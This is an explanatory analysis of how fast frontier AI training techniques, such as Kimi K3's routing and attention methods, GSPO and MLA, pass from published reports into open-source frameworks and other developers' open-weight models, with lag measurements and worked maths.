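# How quickly published technical reports spread frontier AI training know-how to open-weight developers

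## What a technical report passes on, and what counts as reaching other developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest AI models closed, which means they run them on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and others release open-weight models, and most of the leading developers of these are Chinese. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer usually also publishes a technical report describing the model's architecture, data, training and test results.

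A good technical report gives competitors part of a recipe, meaning the information they would need to train a comparable model. How soon they can use it affects how long a technical lead lasts and what a developer would achieve by publishing later or not at all. One bold claim is that frontier training techniques reach other developers through published reports within weeks.

People who write about these reports tend to make a weaker claim. The newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* comes closest with the sentence "Detailed technical reports let the other side build one step further," but it gives no timeframe. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says only that all developers benefit when labs short of computing power respond with new architectures and publish them. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi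 K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen wrote in the South China Morning Post that the model had narrowed China's AI gap with the United States to "a matter of weeks", but that describes how good the models are, and a developer can close such a gap without learning anything from a competitor's report.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that breakthroughs are copied within months, but its examples are weak evidence that technical reports are responsible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months of its release, though OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. Part of what spreads is the knowledge that something can be done. Any test of the within-weeks claim has to separate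 the effect of that knowledge from whatever the written report adds.

### The layers of a release

A release can contain weights, a report, training code, systems software and data. Developers combine these freely, and most of the combinations are called "open."

Weights let a recipient run the model, train it further and study its internals. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, adds that this takes sufficient hardware. Weights also reveal the architecture, because a configuration file has to come with them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper by outsiders, took the layer plan of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from that file, without needing a technical report. The model has 93 layers, of which 69 use one kind of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones) and 24 use another. But nobody can work out the learning rate,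 the order of the data or the failed experiments from the finished weights.

The report supplies some of this history, and reasons for the choices. For example, Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* retells a finding from the Kimi K3 report about schedules for shrinking the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) during training. Moonshot compared two popular schedules and found that "cosine decay" ended with a lower loss, or prediction error, than "warmup stable decay". The comparison took a lot of work because the two schedules perform best with quite different settings, so the team had to search for good settings for each. A reader can learn the result, and the need to tune each schedule separately for a fair comparison, from a few sentences.

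Training code conveys more than a written description because it specifies details that prose leaves vague. Systems software runs beneath the training code and keeps thousands of processors busy and supplied with data. It doesn't directly affect what a model learns, but without it, a team may find a published architecture too slow to train.

Developers withhold training data more often than any other part of a model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that include training data and code along with the weights, and names the Olmo models of the research institute Ai2 and Hugging Face's SmolLM among the examples. Nvidia has released a good amount of the data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe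 that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Even all five layers together would not include all the know-how, which is everything a team must know to make a recipe work. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice or personal contact and find hard to write down.

### Mixture of experts, reinforcement learning and distillation

Three methods come up in nearly every recent report.

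An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, uses all of its parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer instead holds many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Kimi K3 has 896 of these experts in each MoE layer and uses 16 of them for any one token, plus two shared experts that process every token. Each token uses only 104 billion of the model's 2.78 trillion parameters, or under 4 percent. This makes a huge model affordable to run, but tokens have to be balanced across the experts. Experts that receive many tokens early get more training and are then chosen more often, while others receive no tokens and stop learning. The experts also sit on different processors, and the others have to wait for the busiest one.

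Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In RL the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. If the tasks involve using a computer, each attempt needs its own disposable machine, so the engineering can be as demanding as the learning algorithm. Moonshot trained nine versions of Kimi K3 this way, one for each pairing of three domains (general tasks, agent tasks and coding) with three levels of reasoning effort. It set the effort levels with a token budget, and any attempt that exceeded the budget earned a reward of −1.

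Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Classically, the student learns to imitate text that the teacher generated. Moonshot used a variant to merge its nine versions into one. The student generates its own answer, and the reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's, clipped to avoid extreme values. The reward is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Anyone who has a strong model's weights can also use that model as a teacher. A developer can give its own model much of the teacher's ability this way while learning very little about how the teacher was trained.

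### What Moonshot released with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights and a technical report on 27 July. The release also includes three pieces of systems software. Moonshot had already made FlashKDA public, and it released MoonEP and AgentEnv on 27 July. Moonshot shared a lot by current standards, so what it left out is informative.

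Kimi K3's weights come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running them on a system of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used to run such models. The licence is stricter than the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, which required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, any company that sells access to models as a service and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, including its affiliates' revenue, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. These terms apply to users of the weights and, patents aside, do not restrict a team that reads the report and trains its own model.

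The report runs to 47 pages and covers architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation, including tests of hacking ability. Its treatment of the balancing problem shows what prose and a little algebra can carry. Let $s_{ij}$ be the router's score for token $i$ and expert $j$. The router adds a bias $b_j$ to each expert's scores and picks the $k$ highest totals. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open-weight model, nudged each bias up or down by a fixed amount after every training step. With nearly a thousand experts, a fixed nudge either overshoots or takes too long. Moonshot's method, Quantile Balancing, calculates the bias directly:

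1. For each token, find $\alpha_i$, the $(k+1)$-th highest total. This is the score an expert has to beat to win the token.
2. For each expert, compute the margins $s_{ij} - \alpha_i$ over all tokens in the batch.
3. If every expert should receive $q$ tokens, set $b_j$ to minus the $(q+1)$-th largest margin.

Exactly $q$ tokens then clear the bar for that expert, as long as the bars don't change and no scores tie. Neurohive gives an example with eight tokens and four experts, where the loads go from 4, 3, 1 and 0 to 2 each. At full scale there are millions of margins, too many to gather in one place, so each processor counts its own into a histogram and the system adds up the counts. A competent engineer could write a first version from this description alone.

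The attention design is harder to reproduce from the report alone. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot first published in October 2025, replaces the usual growing store of past tokens with a memory of fixed size. The mathematics fits in three lines of code, but running it fast requires specialised programs for graphics processors, known as kernels, and Moonshot released only some of these. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日*, the company's Chinese release statement, says that its FlashKDA kernels process a prompt 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the existing open-source library, flash-linear-attention. But *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of both report and code, found that the public FlashKDA covers only the forward pass, the calculation that turns input into output. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, and Moonshot did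 not release that kernel. Another team can still train with KDA by using the older library or writing the missing kernel, but either way it starts some way behind Moonshot.

MoonEP, the second piece of software, corrects the imbalance that remains among processors within a single step. When too many tokens are routed to one processor's experts, it copies some of those experts to processors with spare capacity, so that every processor handles the same number of tokens. Moonshot proves that a balanced plan always exists if each processor can hold E/R extra experts, where E is the number of experts and R is the number of processors in the group. For 896 experts on 64 processors, that would be 14 extra experts per processor. Moonshot AI's *MoonEP* documentation covers training as well as serving, so this component is more complete than FlashKDA.

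AgentEnv runs the disposable machines used for reinforcement learning (RL). Moonshot created more than 51 million of them while training and testing K3. AgentEnv can pause a machine in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49, which saves a great deal because a machine may spend 98 percent of its time waiting for the model to answer. The repository includes the software for running these machines but no RL code.

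In the study notes *Kimi K3*, Diogenes counts six engineering repositories in the release, all under the permissive MIT or Apache-2.0 licences. The Kimi K3 model itself wrote two of them, which are labelled as demonstrations. The largest omission is the training data. Moonshot described how it collected its training sets but published none of them, and Neurohive concludes that nobody could reproduce the pipeline from scratch.

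### The 2.5-fold figure

Moonshot's headline number for all this work is a gain of roughly 2.5 times in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2. News reports turned this into intelligence per unit of compute, as in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, and the measurement behind the figure is narrower than "intelligence". Moonshot trained models of various sizes with each recipe, fitted curves of loss against compute, and compared them. If $L_{K2}(C)$ is the lowest loss on held-out data that the K2 recipe reaches with compute $C$, then

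$$L_{K3}(C) \approx L_{K2}(2.5\,C).$$

The new recipe needs about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to reach a loss that would take the old recipe $10^{25}$. This ratio does not mean that K3 is two and a half times as capable at any task, and it does not show what the full training run cost.

A competitor that absorbed the entire gain would benefit as much as if it had multiplied its training hardware by 2.5. Whether it can do so depends on where the gain comes from. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) credits the two architectural changes (KDA and Attention Residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on earlier ones), the sparser expert design, and "refined training and data recipes". It gives no breakdown. In experiments earlier in 2026, Moonshot found that a model with Attention Residuals matched a standard one with 20 percent less training compute, a factor of 1.25. If gains multiply,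 a factor of 2 remains for everything else, and an unknown share of that comes from data Moonshot did not release.

The Chinese release statement lists MoonEP among the sources of the 2.5 figure, and Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026) repeats the attribution. On a measure of loss against operations, MoonEP cannot have contributed directly, because a communication library lets each processor perform more operations per day but doesn't change how many are needed to reach a given loss. It may have made so sparse a model practical to train. A recipient should count its benefit separately, in days and dollars.

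OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 but disclosed little about how it trained them. The model card describes the architecture in some detail, but the weights would have revealed most of that anyway. It gives little detail on the pretraining data beyond trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It describes post-training only by reference to reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind o3, another OpenAI model whose recipe the company never published. Lambert's timeline lists both gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as key open-weight models, and both meet the definition. But they have little in common as sources of training technique, so a count of open-weight releases is a poor measure of how much know-how has been shared.

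### Four kinds of arrival

Suppose Moonshot publishes a technique on a Monday. Its arrival at another developer could mean any of four events:

1. It is read: people at the other developer have studied the description and know what to try.
2. It is coded: a working version exists in software that many teams share, such as a training framework.
3. It is used: the other developer has trained a large model with it.
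4. It is matched: the other developer has released a model about as capable as the one the technique came from.

Each has its own lag, the time between publication and the event in question.

Reading a technical report takes days, but deciding how to use it takes longer. By 29 July, two days after K3's release, Diogenes had full notes on it and had checked every released component against its live page. The Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* grew out of several months of discussion about how to take an Olmo-style recipe to the frontier, and drew on Timbers's extensive reading of recent reports.

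Coding can be quick where the originator has already done most of the work. PFCCLab's *MoonEP ❤️ PaddlePaddle* adapts MoonEP to PaddlePaddle, a Chinese deep-learning framework, using a compatibility mode for code written for the more common PyTorch. Using MoonEP in a serious training system takes more work, because the framework must lay out the weights and gradients of all experts in the specific memory arrangement the library requires. Sometimes the originator does the coding itself. Moonshot added support for K3's memory scheme to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, and timed it to appear with the weights. A lag of zero in such a case is evidence of Moonshot's effort rather than of how fast others learn.

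The claim starts to matter when developers use a technique in a training run, but that use is harder to date. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (November 2026) cites the K3 report and describes a text-and-image model that combines KDA layers, in the same three-to-one pattern, with quantile-balanced routing. It appeared three to four months after the K3 report. The team must have settled on the design some time before publishing, so the true lag to adoption was shorter. However, the model has 32 billion parameters, about 1 percent of K3's total, and a technique that works at that size may fail at a hundred times the size. Whether this counts as a "large training run" is a judgement call, but a claim about frontier know-how should probably require a larger one.

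Newspapers report when an open-weight model matches the frontier, but matching is the least reliable guide to what a technical report achieved. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by 93 days on 3 December 2026. Yet closed developers do not publish their full recipes, and open-weight developers may have caught up through their own inventions, more compute or distillation, as well as through one another's reports.

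Much of the disagreement about speed comes from people measuring to different events. The same technique can appear in code repositories within days but take months to appear in large models. The choice of starting date matters as much. KDA reached *Youtu-VL 2.0* three to four months after the K3 report, but thirteen months after Moonshot first published the method in October 2025.

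## Code histories: how fast published methods enter shared training software

A technique's spread is easiest to date when it enters shared software, because open-source projects keep a public, timestamped record of every change to their code. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, used these records to measure how long RL methods take to get from a paper into the software that many teams train with. The median was 30 days, which is good support for the within-weeks claim, but only for methods that were added. Nearly 98 percent of the methods Pan counted had not been added by October 2026.

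### How Pan dated an arrival

Pan followed seven frameworks: verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL. Each runs the whole RL training loop and offers a choice of algorithms. ByteDance maintains verl, Hugging Face maintains TRL and Nvidia maintains NeMo-RL, while no company backs OpenRLHF. A team can switch on a method its framework includes by changing a line or two in a configuration file, but for any other method, someone on the team has to read the paper and write the code.

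To count new methods, Pan collected records of 139,135 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2025 and June 2026. Screening titles and abstracts for language models and RL left 6,939 papers. Of these, Pan found 1,598 that propose a "general method", meaning a new or changed part of RL training that is the paper's main contribution and applies to language models in general rather than to one task. The labels are based only on titles and abstracts, but they matched a manual review on 188 of 200 papers.

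Pan counts a framework as including a method once an implementation reaches the main branch, the official version of the code. Pan's program reads each framework's menu of options at every commit (a recorded change) and matches the options to papers. The matching takes some care because frameworks can use different names for the same method, such as `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL. Pan also searched all the code for papers' arXiv identifiers and found nine more papers with an implementation. The lag runs from a paper's first arXiv version to the date of the commit that added the implementation. Developers sometimes publish a lot of earlier work in one bulk commit, so Pan treats the dates of those commits as upper bounds.

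This is a low bar. Code in an experimental folder or an example script counts as much as a default setting does.

### The methods that got in

The 30-day median comes from the 49 methods from 2025 or later that Pan could date exactly, and their lags vary widely. Going by the dates in Pan's catalogue, 15 of the 49 entered a framework within a week of the paper or before it, while ten took more than 100 days, including four that took more than a year. For five methods, the code was public before the paper. REINFORCE++ was in a framework 55 days early, which is less surprising given that its first author is also the first author of OpenRLHF.

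The methods that became popular arrived faster. Thirteen recent methods are now in three or more frameworks. Pan has exact lags for eleven of them, all of which reached their first framework within 31 days. GSPO, an algorithm from Alibaba's Qwen team, reached TRL in three days, and verl, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime within a week. CISPO's 135-day lag is an upper bound, so the true lag may be much shorter.

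Clip-higher took one day to enter shared training software. It comes from *DAPO* (2025), an open attempt by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others to match DeepSeek's RL results. RL algorithms usually limit how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability, commonly to 20 percent in either direction. Under that rule, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. This makes it hard for unlikely tokens to become likely, and the model soon gives nearly identical answers every time. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28 percent and left the lower one at 20. A framework that already has the 20 percent rule needs only one extra number to support the method.

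The within-weeks claim is specifically about technical reports, and seven methods in Pan's catalogue first appeared in reports on new models. Frameworks added two from DeepSeek-V3.2's report, one on the same day and the other six days later. One from INTELLECT-2 took a day, one from Ring-1T took 17 days and one from InfiGUI-G1 took 20. For CISPO, from MiniMax-M1, there is only a loose upper bound. The last, Skywork-OR1's way of controlling randomness, took 402 days. So methods don't seem to spread more slowly when they first appear in a long model report. However, Pan also read a random sample of other model reports in full, and the results imply that as many as 200 or so more contain a reusable RL change that no framework picked up.

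All these lags end when the first framework adds the method, so a team that relies on one particular framework will often wait longer. The median lag was 25 days for methods that reached verl and 35 for TRL, but 167 for NeMo-RL and 170 for AReaL.

The lag can also include a long period before anyone is interested in the method. GRPO, the algorithm that GSPO modifies, is now in all seven frameworks. DeepSeek published it on 5 February 2024, but no framework had it until 20 January 2025, 350 days later. TRL had existed since 2020, so a framework was available to add it to. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, that same month, in January 2025. GRPO and GSPO are about equally hard to code, so demand probably explains the difference between their lags better than difficulty does.

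### The survivor problem

Frameworks included 37 of the 1,598 general methods, or 2.3 percent. In July 2025, the month GSPO appeared, 43 other papers proposed a general RL method, and two of those methods were added to at least one of the seven frameworks. Pan also grouped the papers by quarter and counted how many had their methods added to a framework within 180 days. That count stayed between 5 and 7 in each of five consecutive quarters while the number of papers per quarter grew from 72 to 386, so the share fell from 6.9 percent to 1.3 percent.

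A median calculated from arrivals alone can't reflect any of this. If $T$ is the time from a paper's publication to its first framework, Pan's data give two quite different facts:

$$\operatorname{median}(T \mid \text{included}) = 30 \text{ days}, \qquad P(T \le 180 \text{ days}) = \frac{30}{1155} \approx 2.6\%.$$

The 1,155 are the general methods that had been public for at least 180 days. (The 30 methods that arrived in time and the 30-day median match by coincidence.) There is no median lag across all published methods, because far fewer than half have arrived. The method in a randomly chosen new RL paper will almost never be in a framework by the next month.

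A second bias arises because Pan's copies of the code date from September and October 2026. A method published in June 2026 had at most four and a half months to be added. If it eventually takes a year, it currently counts as not included and is left out of the median. Only papers from 2025 could have shown lags of over a year, and four did. The median for recent papers may therefore rise as slower methods are added.

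How much this matters depends on what the missing 98 percent are like. Most published methods are probably not worth adopting, and a competitor of Moonshot or DeepSeek doesn't need them. If frameworks picked up nearly everything valuable, 30 days would be a fair estimate of how long a valuable method takes to enter one. But there is little sign that anyone is selecting methods by their value. Pan searched 26,960 discussion threads in the seven projects and found that maintainers had turned away or redirected only 12 of the 1,561 methods that no framework included. For 96 percent of the 1,561, no thread cited the paper. When someone did submit code, the usual obstacle was a lack of response. Of 28 such submissions, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and 13 of those had no reply from anyone with a record of merging changes. Some good methods may well be among them, but a code history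 can't be used to tell which.

### Why GSPO took three days

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) is the best example of fast diffusion in the data, and its mathematics explains most of the speed. It starts from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which works as follows. For a question $x$, the model writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and each response earns a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a response measures how well it did compared with its group:

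$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. Developers typically generate a large batch of responses at once, to keep the hardware busy, and then update the model several times on pieces of that batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for every token $t$:

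$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the current model assigns to the token, given the question and the earlier tokens, and the denominator is the probability under the model that wrote it. Leaving out an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model, GRPO maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t f(w_{i,t}, \hat A_i)\Big], \qquad f(w, A) = \min\big(wA,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

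where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so the model gains nothing by pushing a token further than that in one round. This is the limit that clip-higher loosens on one side.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO's token ratios fail as a correction because this kind of correction relies on averaging over many samples, and GRPO has only one sample of each token. The ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses and can ruin a training run irreversibly. The problem is worst in MoE models. In a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10 percent of the experts activated by a given response changed after a single update, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. The Qwen team had been working around this with Routing Replay, which records which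 experts the old model used and makes the new one reuse them, but requires extra memory and communication.

GSPO replaces all the token ratios in a response with one number, their geometric mean:

$$s_i = \Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\Big)^{1/n_i} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t \log w_{i,t}\Big).$$

The objective then applies the same function $f$ once per response instead of once per token:

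$$J_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i f(s_i, \hat A_i)\Big].$$

If one token in a good 2,000-token response becomes twice as likely and the rest don't change, GRPO gives that token a ratio of 2, far outside the permitted range, and clips it. GSPO gives the whole response a ratio of $2^{1/2000}$, about 1.00035, and weights every token equally. The reward applies to the whole response, so Zheng and colleagues think the correction should too. In their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and scored higher than GRPO for the same compute.

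Adding GSPO to software that already implements GRPO takes almost no new code. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)*, a documentation page for the Swift training library, compares the two algorithms in pseudo-code. They differ by two lines, which average the log-ratios over the response and then use that average for every token. In verl, the GSPO loss is a short function next to the standard loss function, with the paper's formula copied into a comment. TRL users turn on GSPO by setting one option to "sequence".

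Even so, the GSPO paper omits the penalty for drifting from a reference model "for brevity" and never gives the strength of that penalty. Somebody filled this small gap within days, in a public comment on a proposed change to verl. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing papers in TRL, recommends zero and cites that comment. Swift's page cites it too. The GRPO paper left a larger gap. According to Hugging Face, it gave no training settings, so the guide uses those from the DeepSeek-R1 report. The GSPO paper does give its clipping limits, which are 0.0003 and 0.0004, against 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO in the same experiments. These settings are important because a team that copied the formula but kept its old limits would hardly ever clip anything.

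Developers didn't need to know why GSPO works to copy it. At least five frameworks had it two months later, when *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested the algorithm on an MoE model from the same Qwen family, removing the ratio $s_i$ from the update and keeping only the sequence-level clipping. The learning curves with and without the ratio mostly overlapped. The test covered only one model and one set of maths problems, but it suggests that the ratio, which was central to the original argument, may not be what makes GSPO effective.

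The three-day gap for GSPO also leaves out the time before publication. The Qwen team had already trained its latest Qwen3 models with the algorithm when the paper came out, so its lead was three days plus however long it had been using GSPO internally. Code histories don't show how long that was.

### Small changes, large models, other people's code

Pan compared 31 methods from 2025 that frameworks had included with a random sample of 150 that none had. Of the included papers, 41 percent involved training a model of 30 billion parameters or more, compared with 10 percent of the others. Another difference was that 29 percent of the included papers changed only a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss, compared with 9 percent of the others. Methods that add a training stage or an extra model made up 26 percent of the included group and 53 percent of the rest. The first two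 gaps persist, though on small numbers, after removing every paper from a company that maintains one of the frameworks, so companies adding their own work don't fully explain them. These are still only correlations, and a lab that can afford a 30-billion-parameter run may also be better known or better at choosing problems.

Frontier technical reports describe very large runs, so their methods come with evidence of scale, which favours adoption. The preference for small changes counts against much of what they contain, such as Kimi K3's nine-model training pipeline, which can't be added to existing software as one more option the way a new clipping rule can. The 30-day median therefore mostly reflects the parts of a recipe that are easiest to move.

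Releasing code made no visible difference, as 44 percent of papers in each group linked to training code in their first version. Readers on the Hugging Face discussion page for *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* were asking for an open-source implementation and the team's verl code, but the frameworks had their own versions of GSPO almost immediately because the formula is enough to implement a two-line change. The same does not apply to the systems software in a release like Kimi K3's, where a missing kernel can take a skilled engineer a long time to replace.

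For widely used methods, people other than the paper's authors wrote most of the framework code, rebuilding the technique from its written description. The methods now in three or more frameworks got there through 70 separate additions. Named people outside the paper's author list made 40 of these, and the authors made 6. Pan couldn't identify the programmer in 18 cases, and the other 6 additions were for methods from blog posts without an author list. Authors were more active among methods that reached only one framework, where they made the first addition in 13 of 38 cases, usually as an example script.

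Developers didn't have to write much code to add a method. Their submissions changed a median of 117 lines in the framework's own package and were open for a median of 6.5 days before a maintainer accepted them, so most of a 30-day lag probably passes before anyone opens the submission. Copying a method still goes wrong sometimes. NeMo-RL's developers withdrew their first GSPO code a day after adding it and needed four more days to fix the tests.

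### From the menu to a large training run

Pan's code data show which methods training software includes, but not who uses them, and a method can be available for a year without anyone selecting it. To find out which of the 13 widely included methods developers said they had used, Pan read the RL sections of 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. The reports appeared between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and June 2026 (Ling and Ring 2.6).

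Eight of the 13 methods appear in at least one report, but each report mentions few of them. Six reports mention at least one method, and four mention none: DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron came before most of the methods existed, Moonshot kept its earlier algorithm for Kimi K2, and OpenAI gave no detail for gpt-oss. Three reports describe a variant under the developer's own name for it. For six methods, the table lists the framework lag and the first report from a different developer that mentions the method.

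| Method | What it changes | Published | First framework | First other developer's report in Pan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Skips questions the model always or never gets right | March 2025 | 17 days | MiniMax-M1, June 2025 |
| Clip-higher | Raises the upper clipping limit | March 2025 | 1 day | LongCat-Flash-Thinking, September 2025 |
| Dr. GRPO | Removes two normalising steps from GRPO | March 2025 | 4 days before the paper | LongCat-Flash-Thinking, September 2025 |
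| CISPO | Caps a token's weight without dropping the token | June 2025 | up to 135 days | none |
| GSPO | Uses one ratio per response | July 2025 | 3 days | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, January 2026 |
| Masked importance sampling | Ignores tokens on which the generating and training software disagree too much | October 2025 | 17 days | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 |

The gaps in the last column run from three to eight months, while the framework lags are mostly days. As with *Youtu-VL 2.0*, the actual time from publication to first use was shorter. The sample is also small, at thirteen reports, and leaves out models whose abstracts don't mention RL, including Qwen3, so earlier users may exist. A team may also try a method and drop it. MiniMax, a major developer, did this with clip-higher in June 2025, three months after the method was published and well before any report in the sample lists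 it as adopted.

The reports also cast doubt on the idea that large developers learn new methods through shared frameworks. Seven of the 13 models, from five developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI, Meituan and MiniMax), were trained on in-house systems. An eighth report doesn't name its system, and a ninth names NeMo-Aligner, Nvidia's predecessor to NeMo-RL. Only four models used one of the seven frameworks, and some of their developers had ties to the framework they used. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on its own NeMo-RL, and GLM-4.5 was trained with slime, two of whose authors also co-wrote the GLM-4.5 report. The date a method reached TRL matters little to a company with its own system, because its engineers can read the paper and add two lines of code themselves, perhaps sooner than the frameworks did.

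The dates when frameworks add methods are more informative about smaller teams, which depend on the methods frameworks offer. For example, *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents in several stages, uses GSPO in every stage, fourteen months after the algorithm appeared. For large developers, the overlap between methods in frameworks and methods in reports is harder to interpret. Framework developers may have copied the labs, the labs may have taken ideas from the frameworks, or both may have read the same papers, and Pan doesn't claim to know which.

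Pan's measurements also cover only RL, the part of a recipe most likely to spread this way. A team can add a new RL loss to a model it already has and see within a short run whether training is more stable. Changes to a model's architecture or pretraining optimiser usually have to be made before a much longer and more expensive run starts, and they do not appear in these seven code histories.

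## Techniques traced from one model report to the next

Changes to a model's architecture or optimiser (the rule that turns training errors into changes to the model's weights) spread more slowly than RL methods. The five techniques in the table took between nine and eighteen months from first publication to use in another developer's large model, compared with a median of 30 days for the RL methods that entered shared software. "Large" means at least 100 billion parameters, the cut-off Pan used for model reports.

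| Technique | What it does | First published | First large model from another developer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained MoE | Splits experts into many small ones | January 2024, by DeepSeek | Kimi K2, July 2025, or an earlier model | at most 18 months |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | Compresses the stored record of past tokens | May 2024, with DeepSeek-V2 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
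| Muon | Evens out each update to a weight matrix | October 2024, by Keller Jordan and collaborators | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | Replaces the record of past tokens with a fixed-size memory | late 2024, by researchers at MIT and Nvidia | Qwen3.5, early 2026 | about 14 months |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | Gives that memory finer control over forgetting | October 2025, by Moonshot | GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | 10 months |

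Each lag ends at the adopter's release date, so it includes training time. Kimi K2's lag is only seven months if counted from the report on DeepSeek-V3, which also used MLA and fine-grained experts.

### How Moonshot built on DeepSeek's design

A language model uses every earlier token when it generates the next one. Ordinary attention stores two vectors for each earlier token: a key, which is compared with the current token's query to measure relevance, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Each layer has many attention heads, each with its own keys and values. With $n_h$ heads and $d_h$ numbers in each key or value, a layer stores $2 n_h d_h$ numbers per token, which takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation.

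MLA stores a compressed version instead. It multiplies the token's internal representation $h_t$ by a matrix that shortens it:

$$c_t = W^{\text{down}} h_t, \qquad \text{where } c_t \text{ has far fewer than } n_h d_h \text{ entries.}$$

Other matrices expand $c_t$ into keys and values for all the heads. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's methods, explains that the usual way of marking a token's position doesn't work on compressed keys, so MLA also keeps one short key that carries the position and that all the heads share. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model needs to store only $c_t$ and this short key, and that it performs about as well as a model with ordinary attention.

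Fine-grained MoE splits experts into smaller ones so that a model can combine them in more ways. A layer with 16 experts that activates 2 per token has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and activating 8 of the resulting 64 raises that to over 4.4 billion, with the same computation per token. This lets experts specialise more narrowly. DeepSeek also added a shared expert.

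Moonshot adopted both ideas in Kimi K2. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's and lists the two models' dimensions side by side. Both models have 61 layers and activate 8 experts per token, but Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the attention heads from 128 to 64.

Moonshot had a working design from DeepSeek's report, but it still had to run its own experiments before making these changes, to find out which parts suited a larger model meant for long tasks. In small models, going from 32 experts per active expert, the ratio in DeepSeek-V3, to 48 reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by about 13 percent. Doubling the number of attention heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent, while going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the computation needed to process a 128,000-token text by 83 percent.

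Interest in MLA may also have come late. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers on MLA outside DeepSeek's own models, including one about adding it to any transformer. Both papers date from February 2025, nine months after DeepSeek-V2 and one month after DeepSeek-R1 made the company famous. GRPO gained framework support at almost the same time, 350 days after its publication.

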